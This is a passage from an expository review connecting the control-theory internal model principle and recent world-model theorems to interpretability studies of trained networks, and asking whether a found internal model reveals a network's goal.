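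Nayebi also derives what the paper calls informational modularity. If the bets fall into separate groups, the memory must preserve the distinctions each group requires. But the memory could store these distinctions mixed together, so this property is weaker than the modularity in Wentworth's agent-like structure problem, where the world model is a separate subsystem.

### What kind of causal knowledge?

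An extracted model describes the effects of the agent's actions, but it may leave out other causal facts. Suppose two lamps always change together, and one controls the other. An agent that knows how its actions affect the pair can plan for any goal without knowing which lamp controls the other. If somebody cut the wire between them, the agent would need to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

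Even a perfect transition model doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with a pair of environments that can be pictured as two machines, each with a button, a light and a hidden coin toss. In the first machine, the coin alone determines whether the light comes on. In the second, pressing the button reverses the result. In both machines the light comes on half the time, whether or not the agent presses the button, so the transition probabilities are identical. But when the light comes on without the agent pressing the button, a press would have made no difference in the first machine and would have kept the light off in the second.

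### Agents that are good at only some things

Real agents are rarely competent at every goal. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) call an action an *affordance* in a given state if it reliably does what the agent intends there. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot hand next to the block, but not for one on the other side of the room. They prove that if an agent performs well on most long tasks made up of such actions, its policy contains an accurate model of what those actions do, but not necessarily of anything else.

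The researchers also simulated a robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the results of possible moves, and a search used the predictions to find a plan. With three blocks, a search over all moves found no successful plan within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first listed the feasible moves, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average. These figures come from only four runs. They suggest that a partial model is useful for planning, but the experiment doesn't test the theorem, because the researchers supplied the model instead of extracting it from a policy.

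*World Models in Pieces* (2026) also starts from the fact that agents perform unevenly. It certifies the extracted model one transition at a time, using only the agent's performance on goals that test that transition.

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much can be learned about an environment from an agent's competence at a single goal. Their agent maximises one reward in an environment with N states and M actions. An observer initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. They prove that learning the optimal policy gives the observer exactly N log₂ M bits of information about the environment.

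The proof uses a symmetry. A policy assigns one action to each state, so with N states and M actions there are M^N policies. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and learning which one is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of M^N.

With the 20 states and 5 actions of the earlier experiments, this comes to about 46 bits. That environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy contains about a fortieth of a bit for each, far too little for a usable model. The result also depends on the observer's starting assumptions, which give zero probability to environments like the perfectly insulated room, where every policy is optimal and learning the policy reveals nothing. Harwood and colleagues explicitly make no claim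 about the form an internal model must take.

### How this differs from the internal model principle

| | Linear internal model principle | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | One, keeping the error at zero | Many, given to the agent one at a time |
| Required performance | The error vanishes, even after small changes to the plant | Success within a fixed fraction of the best possible |
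| What the model covers | The exosystem | All the states the agent can be in |
| Are the effects of actions in the model? | No | Yes |
| Accuracy | Exact | Approximate, and better for deeper goals |
| Where the model is | In the controller's own dynamics | In the policy |

The two results apply to different cases. The integral controller in the sunny room has one goal and doesn't measure the disturbance, whereas Richens and colleagues assume an agent with many goals that observes everything. They also assume that every state is reachable from every other. A constant disturbance violates this assumption because no action can turn weak sunshine into strong sunshine.

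The pursuit on the ring comes closer to meeting both sets of conditions. The original pursuer has only one goal, so the newer theorem doesn't apply to it. But suppose the pursuer could choose its moves and accept other goals, such as staying two squares behind the target or meeting it on square 3. If it did well at enough of them, we could work out from its policy how the target moves and how each of the pursuer's own moves changes the pursuer's position. The internal model principle guarantees only the first.

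The internal model principle was seriously hard to apply to trained networks because their performance is only approximate, and the newer theorems largely remove this obstacle. The models they describe are also much closer to what AI researchers mean by a world model. However, both the principle and the newer theorems take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with planning, which derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which derives a goal from a policy and an environment. Their method derives the environment from a policy and a goal, so it can't be used to discover the goal.

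### Recoverable or stored?

A policy can determine a world model without any part of the network containing one. In the door example, the robot only chose between two options, and the number 0.25 first appeared when the researcher worked out where the choices switched.

A lookup table could make the same choices. The test environment had 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts for each, a table of 50,000 entries would cover the first choice in every either-or goal. Another 400 entries could give the next move from each state toward every other state. An agent using this table would perform well on all the goals that the proof uses, and the algorithm would extract an accurate world model from it, even though none of its entries is a prediction of what will happen after an action.

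Richens and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They do claim that learning the policy requires learning at least as much information about the environment as the model contains, because a fixed procedure turns the policy into the model. Since the policy is a function of the network's internal activity, that information must be in the activity too.

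They also see an advantage over probes. When a researcher trains a probe to read a world model from a network, it may be unclear whether the model was in the network or in the probe. Their algorithm is the same for every agent and is not trained on the agent or the environment, so it avoids the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted mappings.

This establishes that the information is in the network, but solving the agent-like structure problem requires finding a component that other parts of the network can use. Limiting the network's size might partly help to show that such a component exists. The 25 choices for each transition all follow from one number, the value of k at which the agent switches. A network too small to store 50,000 separate choices could store 2,000 of these numbers instead, which would form a table of transition probabilities accurate to within a few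 hundredths. Altair's proposal to limit the length of a policy's description relies on a similar idea. But none of these theorems rules out that a network might compress the choices in some other way.

The extracted model may also differ from the one the agent uses, if it has one. The algorithm recovers the true transition probabilities, to within the error limit, and not the agent's beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm would recover the beliefs if the agent performed well by the standards of its own model, but this assumes that the agent has a model. An agent could know a lot about its environment but plan so badly that its choices don't reflect this knowledge. In that case the algorithm might miss the model, while a probe of the network's activity could still find it.

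## What has been found inside trained networks?

Researchers have looked for models inside networks that handle cubes, fly drones, play board games and write text. Their findings differ in strength. For a network that controls the temperature of the sunny room, the possible findings run from weakest to strongest:

1. *Decodable*: a probe can read the strength of the sunshine from the network's activity.
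2. *Causally used*: editing that activity changes the heating or cooling as a real change in the sunshine would.
3. *Predictive of dynamics*: the network contains a rule for how the sunshine changes, and not only a record of its present strength.
4. *Running without input*: the activity keeps following the sunshine when the network receives no news of it.

The control theorem requires the last of these, because the controller must keep sending the cancelling command once the error is zero. The network must also use the activity to regulate something, because the rock on the beach runs without input too.

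### Robot policies that identify their hardware

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a recurrent network to turn and flip a cube with a robotic hand. The training simulations varied the cube's size and mass, the strength of gravity and other physical parameters. The network never received these values, so it could only infer them from how the cube responded.

The researchers trained a probe, a small network with 64 hidden units, to predict from the memory whether a parameter was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the probe was little better than chance. Within ten seconds, its accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. The researchers suggest that size matters more when the hand turns a face of the cube. A second policy, which tossed a block around to reorient it, stored more information about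 mass.

They also wiped the memory partway through simulated trials. Over a normal trial, the time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds, to roughly 4 seconds. The first flip after a wipe took much longer, so the policy was using something in its memory. But a wipe erases everything at once, so it can't show that the policy used the cube's size in particular.

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained a far smaller network to fly four-rotor drones. They first trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained a single recurrent network with 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. It flew ten real drones, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without further training. A linear probe could estimate a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the network's 16 memory units, explaining about 95% of the variation between drones.

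The thrust-to-weight ratio is a property of the plant, but the internal model principle requires a model of the disturbance. Another of their experiments, in which they rested a tool on top of a flying drone, is closer to the theorem. The drone adapted to the extra weight and showed no lasting loss of height. An integrator in the network's memory would explain this result, because the weight acts as a constant disturbance. A revised estimate of the thrust-to-weight ratio would also explain it, because the network could then raise the thrust without adding up errors over time.

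One result weakly favours the second explanation. In a simulator whose drone had a ratio of about 12, well above the training limit of 5, the height error was substantial. A working integrator would eventually remove a constant height error even at that ratio. However, some of the error may have come from following a moving target, and a single integrator doesn't always remove that kind of error.

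What a policy keeps in memory also depends on what its sensors leave out. *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?* (2026) compared quadrotor policies with and without memory. Removing the memory made almost no difference to the tracking error when the policy received the quadrotor's exact velocity, but it roughly doubled the error when the velocity was hidden, so here too the memory supplied information about the plant.

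### Steady errors and disturbance models

An integrator should be the easiest internal model to recognise, because it is a stored value that does not change when the error is zero. No published study appears to have found an integrator that a network controller learned by itself. In the clearest recent cases, engineers supplied the disturbance model and learning only adjusted it.

*End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) describes a small drone that held its position in a strong crosswind. Its controller estimates the disturbance, treats it as constant over each prediction step, and corrects the estimate from the measured position. Learning tuned the size of the corrections, and the steady position error went to zero. Two hand-tuned controllers also had disturbance estimators but kept a residual error throughout the flight. An internal model of the right kind therefore doesn't guarantee perfect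 regulation in practice.

The drone in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) has an encoder that summarises the recent flight in a few numbers, and a fixed policy whose actions depend on those numbers. When the wind shifted to a direction that the numbers could already represent, tracking recovered in about one second. The encoder receives new flight data throughout, so the recovery doesn't show that its summary would persist without that data.

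*Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a flight policy a disturbance signal from a separate recurrent network. After a change in the drone's physical properties, the network's estimate settled with an error of about 3% to 7%, which was good enough for accurate tracking. The paper argues that the policy needs a consistent signal more than an exact one. This fits the theorem, which doesn't require the controller's state to equal the disturbance.

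An output that matches the disturbance is weaker evidence of an internal model. *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (2026) adds a learned compensator to a conventional controller and tests it in 100 simulations against oscillations not used in training. The compensator's signal oscillated along with the disturbance. But any controller that cancels an oscillation has to send an oscillating command, so the signal could equally be a response to the error.

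A network's memory also has limits. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, point out that a PID controller is exactly a small linear recurrent network whose memory holds the running sum of the errors and the latest error. They prove that an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, can't reproduce a PID controller with integral action for all time. Each of the LSTM's hidden values stays between −1 and 1, so its output can't exceed a fixed bound, but an integrator's output would grow without limit if the error stayed at 1 forever.

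This proof matters less in a loop that works, because the error disappears and the sum stops growing. The sunny room needed a stored value of only 1, which an LSTM could supply. Leaks are a more practical concern. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues note that an exact integral requires the gates that control the LSTM's memory to take extreme values, which the standard design doesn't allow. An LSTM can still learn to add up errors over the length of time it trained on, so researchers should expect to find a good approximation to an integrator.

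Automated search can produce something like integral action without being designed to. *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (2023) evolved short programs to balance a pole on a cart whose physical properties kept changing. One program was a generalisation of a PID controller, with a memory that accumulates past observations and actions. Brief algebra was enough to show this because the program was only a few lines long.

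There is also evidence against integrators in some trained networks. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* analysed agents that solved mazes and simple video games. Their memory was *contractive* near the activity patterns that the policies settled into, meaning that two slightly different memory states became more alike with every step if both received the same input. An integrator isn't contractive, because two different stored values stay equally far apart while the error is zero. However, the mazes and games didn't require the agents to cancel a lasting disturbance, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an integrator in these networks.

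### Memories that track beliefs

An agent that can't see the whole state of its environment would ideally update its beliefs by Bayesian filtering. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* reports that networks learned to do something similar when trained only to predict each action's long-term reward. As they learned, their hidden states came to track the correct belief.

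In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind trained recurrent agents on many versions of simple tasks, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. The trained agents behaved almost like Bayes-optimal agents, and each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other. This resembles the correspondence between controller and exosystem in Wonham's theorem.

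These agents kept receiving observations, though. An agent could track beliefs perfectly and stop doing so the moment its observations stopped.

The memory may instead hold another quantity that varies with the belief. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a recurrent policy's memory tracks how much the best achievable future cost would change if the state changed slightly. In the sunny room, the memory might hold how much one more degree would change that cost, instead of the strength of the sunshine. The two would often rise and fall together, so a probe for one could succeed because the network stores the other. Their experiments support this best for networks they explicitly trained to store this quantity.

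### Board positions

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move turns over any lines of the opponent's discs that it traps. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a *transformer* (the type of network behind most language models), on lists of moves alone, with no mention of a board. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), the network was trained on 20 million games and learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

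Li and colleagues could read the state of each square from the network's activity, but needed nonlinear probes to do it well. Neel Nanda and others found in 2023 that a linear probe was enough if it labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

A high score for such a probe can be misleading, because much of the board is easy to guess. Discs never leave the board, so one can tell from the list of moves which squares are occupied, and guess the colours by assuming that no disc turns over. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much a probe adds to this guess. If the guess were right for 90% of squares and the probe for 99%, the probe would close nine-tenths of the gap between the guess and perfect accuracy. OthelloGPT's linear probe was right 99% of the time and closed 92% of the gap, so the network keeps track of which discs have turned over.

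The network also uses this information. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes experiments in which editing the activity that represents the board changed the predicted moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board.

Networks don't always divide the world as a person would. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that had learned Sudoku from worked solutions and solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Its activity was organised around the groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than cell by cell as in Othello. Replacing parts of this activity confirmed that the network used it. A researcher probing only for individual cells could have missed this structure.

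These are models of the present state, which Richens and colleagues don't count as world models. Applying the rule for flipping discs is a kind of dynamics, but OthelloGPT works out the board from the full record of moves and has nothing to update until it is given the next one.

### Plans in Sokoban and chess

The most detailed evidence that a network predicts the results of its own actions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

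Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that learned Sokoban by trial and error and had no built-in component for predicting the results of its moves. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 values in each layer for every square. Linear probes reading this memory predicted, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which a box would next leave. They did much better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do.

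The predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes became more accurate. In some puzzles, the network first marked a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

To test whether these plans guide the agent, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's memory to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent or the box towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits and after edits of the same size in random directions.

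| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random edit | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random edit | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Most of these levels could be solved without planning far ahead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used levels that short-sighted play fails to solve, where influencing the agent required more precise edits.

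Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. They examined all 96 *channels* of such a network, each of which stores one value per square, and classed 59 as *path channels*. Most of these mark squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The difference is not just due to there being more path channels, because erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still cut the share by 41.3%.

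The weights between these channels contain part of a model of the game. If a channel marks a square where a box will move right, the weights pass the mark on to the next square to the right, where the push would put the box. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so another route can replace it.

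The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying these weights by 1.4. A table of memorised positions could not be extended to a larger board in this way. They found the same kind of weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

This network comes closer than any other described here to the agent structure that Altair and Wentworth were looking for, though it isn't modular in Wentworth's sense. The same weights predict where a box will go and extend the plan, so a researcher can't separate the world model from the search. It is a real example of the mixed design that one of Wentworth's commenters raised as a difficulty.

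The control theorem has little bearing on Sokoban because nothing on the board moves unless the agent moves it, so there is no changing disturbance to model. The network also kept receiving a picture of the board while the agent stood still, so its plans developed under constant input rather than without input.

The evidence from chess is narrower. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, and found that a probe could predict its best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in selected positions. Editing the network's activity on the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on which move the program chose. Bush and colleagues accept this as evidence of look-ahead, but note that the study didn't investigate a wider ability to plan.

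### Language models

A language model predicts the next piece of text, and for some kinds of text the best way to do so is to track a hidden state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* tests whether a transformer does this, using sequences from an artificial process whose hidden states the researchers knew. After each symbol, an ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state. With three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences can form a fractal pattern. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol and found the same pattern in a linear projection of its activity.

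This goes beyond finding the current state, because the pattern depends on how the hidden state changes and how each symbol should change an observer's beliefs. But every update uses a new symbol, as with the agents that track beliefs.

Language models can also plan text in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its activity represented possible final words for that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted an unrelated word, it often wrote a line that led naturally to that word. The model was therefore using this activity to plan its own output, but the experiment didn't include an outside process that the model had to track.

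### Good predictions from an incoherent model

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a network can predict well without a single consistent model behind its predictions. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, and the transformers almost always predicted a legal next turn.

The researchers then tested whether the transformers allowed the same turns after different routes to the same junction, and often they didn't. The researchers also reconstructed a map from the transformers' directions. It contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. When they forced detours, the transformers found valid routes much less often.

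Their follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tested a transformer that had learned to predict the paths of planets accurately. After further training to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity and implied different laws for different sets of solar systems. The paper concludes that the network behaved as if it had learned heuristics that work only for particular tasks.

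*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) considers whether OthelloGPT exploits superficial statistics or continuously maintains a representation of the board. But a network can maintain an accurate representation of the board with many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about the game, to describe individual units. It also accepts that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

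The networks differed in practice when they faced unfamiliar situations. The Sokoban network's weights still worked, after an adjustment, on a board 16 times the usual area, while a few detours disrupted the taxi networks. A test for an internal model therefore has to include conditions that the network didn't train on, such as a slightly changed plant.

Even networks with an explicit world model can succeed while the model is wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined three systems that learn to predict how their internal description of the environment will change after each action. They gave each system a starting observation and a recorded list of actions, and had it predict without further observations. They then scored how closely its prediction matched the description it would have formed from observing the environment,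 with 100% meaning perfect agreement.

The table gives results for two of the systems, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on the task of swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. TD-MPC2 trains on rewards as well as predictions, while LeWM trains only on predictions and plans with them afterwards.

| System | Input | Agreement after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and the velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
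| LeWM | True state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | One image and the velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

With images, TD-MPC2 did the task about as well as before, although its long-range predictions were nearly worthless. Its other learned parts, which estimate future rewards and propose actions, compensated for them. When the researchers planned with the predictions alone, versions with poor predictions did much worse. LeWM shows the opposite pattern. It predicted well over 30 steps, but swinging the pole up takes longer than that.

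Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also showed that probes can miss such failures. In a simulated controller, they left the description of the current state intact but added errors to the rule for predicting the next state. Probes still read the current state perfectly, but the reward fell. A decodable state is therefore poor evidence that a network's dynamics are right, and the theorem is about the dynamics.

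### How many reach the theorem's standard?

None of these studies shows that a trained controller learned an internal model in the theorem's sense. The table lists the main findings from weakest to strongest. "Not shown" means the experiments described above don't establish the property.

| Network | What researchers found | Causally used? | Predictive of dynamics? | Runs without input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
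| Quadrotor policy | Thrust-to-weight ratio | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cube-turning hand | Size of the cube | Only for the memory as a whole | Not shown | Not shown |
| Transformer trained on an artificial process | Beliefs about hidden states | Not shown | Yes | No, it needs each new symbol |
| OthelloGPT | Positions of the discs | Yes | Only the effects of given moves | No, it needs each new move |
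| Sokoban network | Future moves | Yes | Partly | Not shown |
| LeWM with the true state | State of the cart and pole | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the actions |

LeWM comes closest, but its designers built it to predict without observations, and it predicts the plant. No outside disturbance acted on the cart, so there was no exosystem for it to model.

The lack of positive results is only weak evidence that trained controllers lack internal models, because hardly anyone has run the decisive experiment. Most of the tasks had no exosystem or a very simple one, and most of the researchers were studying planning or the network's knowledge of the current state.

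The quadrotor policy would be a good place to start. Its code is public, and it is small enough for a researcher to calculate the eigenvalues of its memory directly. The researcher could let the simulated drone settle in a steady wind, then freeze its observations, with the position error set to zero, and check whether the motor commands persist. The policy also receives its own previous command as an input, so the researcher would have to keep feeding each new command back in, as with a context window.

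The eigenvalues would show how long any stored correction lasts. The policy trained at 100 steps per second, so a stored correction would decay by half in about 0.7 seconds with an eigenvalue of 0.99, and in about 7 seconds with one of 0.999. In a wind that blows steadily for a minute, only an eigenvalue much closer to 1 would approximate an integrator well.

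## Does having an internal model show that a network has a goal?

The internal model principle infers a model from robust regulation, so finding a model doesn't by itself show that a network has a goal. Suppose a researcher freezes the quadrotor policy's observations and finds that its memory holds a correction steady, as an integrator would. Concluding from this that holding position is one of the network's goals would reverse the principle's inference, a mistake logicians call *affirming the consequent*. Similarly, a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed a car.

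The theorem does imply that a network without an internal model doesn't regulate robustly. Biologists can use Sontag's version in the same way to reject proposed mechanisms for a cell. Even this inference is uncertain for trained networks, because the researcher may have looked for the model in the wrong place, and because a network that leaves a small error doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

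### Models without goals

A conventional weather simulator models the weather by solving equations for the motion and temperature of the air, but it isn't working to bring about the heatwaves it forecasts.

Engineers wrote that simulator, but a network can also acquire a model through training that rewards only prediction. GraphCast, a weather network from Google DeepMind, learned from 40 years of records to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the two most recent ones. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, examined it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. One of the 4,096 patterns in their dictionary was active around tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of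 an AI Weather Model* (2026) traces another pattern through the life of Hurricane Dorian.

MacMillan and Ouellette then strengthened or weakened their cyclone pattern at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, and the storm became stronger or weaker accordingly. A 50% increase made the storm grow out of control, but after smaller changes it kept roughly its usual path and died out over land.

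GraphCast therefore does well by the standards for finding models inside networks. Researchers can decode the cyclone pattern, the network uses it, and the forecast runs for ten days on the network's own predictions, with no new observations. Yet GraphCast can't affect a hurricane, and its training didn't favour one kind of weather over another. The cyclone pattern is no evidence that GraphCast's goal is to predict accurately, though someone could describe its goal that way.

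Some researchers want to build powerful systems that have a world model but no goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would use a world model to estimate the probabilities of different answers to a question. The paper classes this system as not goal-directed because the system wouldn't act to move its environment towards a preferred state. It classes pre-trained language models the same way. The paper also considers how the system might become an agent despite its design, so a network that starts as a pure predictor might not remain one.

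### Regulation that few people would call a goal

A thermostat with a high enough gain keeps a room within a hundredth of a degree of its target without an internal model of the disturbance. So the lack of a model is weak evidence that a network isn't holding something nearly steady.

A heater with an integrator has an internal model and regulates perfectly, but few people would say it has a goal. However, Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70, in a generalised sense of "represents" and "aims" that doesn't require a mind.

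People who disagree about whether the heater has a goal disagree about what "goal" means, so no experiment on the heater will settle the question. They can more easily agree that it has a *target*, a value to which it returns a variable after a disturbance. A test based on the internal model principle can at best detect targets, and it can't show whether having a target amounts to having a goal.

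### One model, opposite goals

Even when a system has a target, its internal model doesn't reveal what the target is. In the sunny room, the internal model is dz/dt = 0 whether someone sets the thermostat to 15 degrees or 25. It is still dz/dt = 0 if someone reverses the wires, so that the command is z instead of −z and the device heats the room when it is already too warm. Almost any error then grows instead of shrinking. But if a researcher holds the error at zero, z stays constant with either wiring, and nobody could tell the two devices apart by watching z.

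World models are just as flexible. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) had a simulated agent explore without a task. The agent sought out situations where five predictors disagreed about what would happen next, and it learned a world model from what it saw. The researchers specified a reward only afterwards, and the agent learned to earn it by practising inside the world model, with no further experience of the environment.

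One of the simulated bodies was a cheetah. The reward for running backward was

r = max(0, min(−v/10, 1)),

where v is the forward speed in metres per second. Running backward at 5 metres per second earned 0.5, and running forward earned nothing. A second reward did the opposite. The same world model was good enough for both tasks, and for flipping forward and backward as well. Nobody could have worked out from the model which way the cheetah was going to run, because the model existed before the agent received either reward.

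However, a model can contain traces of a goal. Sekar and colleagues also tested an agent whose experience all came from learning to run forward. It ran forward well but did about as badly on the other three tasks as an agent that had explored at random. A researcher who found that a model was accurate only for forward motion might guess that the agent had been rewarded for running forward. This would be weak evidence, since an agent that had seen only forward motion would have the same gaps whatever its reward.

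### Recovering a goal from behaviour

According to Richens and colleagues, any two of the world model, the goal and the policy can help to find the third. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal using the other two.

A researcher who has found a world model inside a network can also observe the network's policy by running it. Usually many goals fit both the world model and the policy, even though the two together should be enough to find the goal.

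*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why observing a system's behaviour may not reveal its reward. First, if every action earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Second, doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best. Third, two quite different rewards can favour the same behaviour. For example, a heating system might have learned to keep either the room warm or the radiator hot. Both goals require the same commands on cold, dark days, but when the sun warms the room, only a system that learned to keep the radiator hot continues heating. If the system acts optimally, researchers can remove this third ambiguity by watching it in enough different environments.

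Rewards can also differ in ways that never affect the best behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on an older result about *potential shaping*. For example, a designer could give every square of a maze a score, then add the score of each square the agent enters to its reward and subtract the score of each square it leaves. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, these changes add up to the same total on every route between two given squares, so the best route stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that ambiguity about the reward is often harmless, because all the plausible rewards may lead to the same result in a given application.

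The ambiguity is worse if the agent might be bad at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Suppose a heater in a cold room can either heat or do nothing:

| Reward | For heating | For doing nothing | Planner | Result |
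|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0 | Choose the highest reward | Heat |
| −R | −1 | 0 | Choose the lowest reward | Heat |

The heater may be a competent controller that favours warmth or a perfectly incompetent one that favours cold. Both behave identically in every room, so further observation can't distinguish them. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both the preference and the competence adds almost nothing to the description. An even simpler explanation is that the heater favours nothing and just has a fixed habit of heating. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about how an agent turns its preferences into actions, and that they can't get these assumptions from its behaviour.

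They were concerned about machines that learn human preferences, where serving −R instead of R could be disastrous. The choice between R and −R doesn't affect predictions of what a network will do as long as the planner stays the same. It would matter if further training made the incompetent planner competent, since the heater would then stop heating and leave the room cold.

Reading the network's world model can also help distinguish its goal from a false belief. If a heater runs on a hot day, its goal may be heat, or its model may wrongly represent the day as cold. Chalmers describes a classic principle on which, roughly, a system desires the outcomes that its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. A researcher who knows the model can therefore work out what the heater's actions would achieve if the model were right.

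Reading a world model from inside a network has a real advantage over watching the network's behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in new environments from its behaviour alone, assuming that a world model guides it. Reading the model from inside provides a different kind of information. For example, Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a coarse map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal square. The network's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks wrong on the real grid may be a good one on the map, and then it isn't evidence of a different goal.

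### The best case for the test

An internal model is much better evidence of a target if the researcher also traces its connections. In the sunny room, the integrator changes only when the room's temperature is wrong, and its command pushes the temperature back. Without the integrator, the room settles at the wrong temperature whenever the sun shines. These facts suggest that room temperature is the target. GraphCast fails this stricter test because its forecasts don't affect the weather, and the heater with reversed wires fails because it makes errors larger.

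Chalmers notes that most theories of what internal states represent appeal to information, use, or both. A state carries information about whatever it normally varies with, and its use is its effect on later processing and behaviour. A probe alone checks only for information. A disturbance model in a working feedback loop both carries information about the disturbance and affects the system's later behaviour.

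The connections also distinguish a target from its side effects. A heater that keeps a room at 20 degrees also keeps the candles in it solid, but it responds when someone opens a window and not when someone melts a candle with a lighter. The same method can show that the target isn't quite what it seemed. If someone holds an ice pack against the thermometer, the heater overheats the room until the thermometer reads 20 again, so strictly speaking it regulates the thermometer's temperature. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* has a similar example of a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow.

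Knowing a system's target may still reveal little about what it will do. A drone that holds its height in a gusty wind could be delivering medicine or spying on a neighbour.

### Does the observer supply the target?

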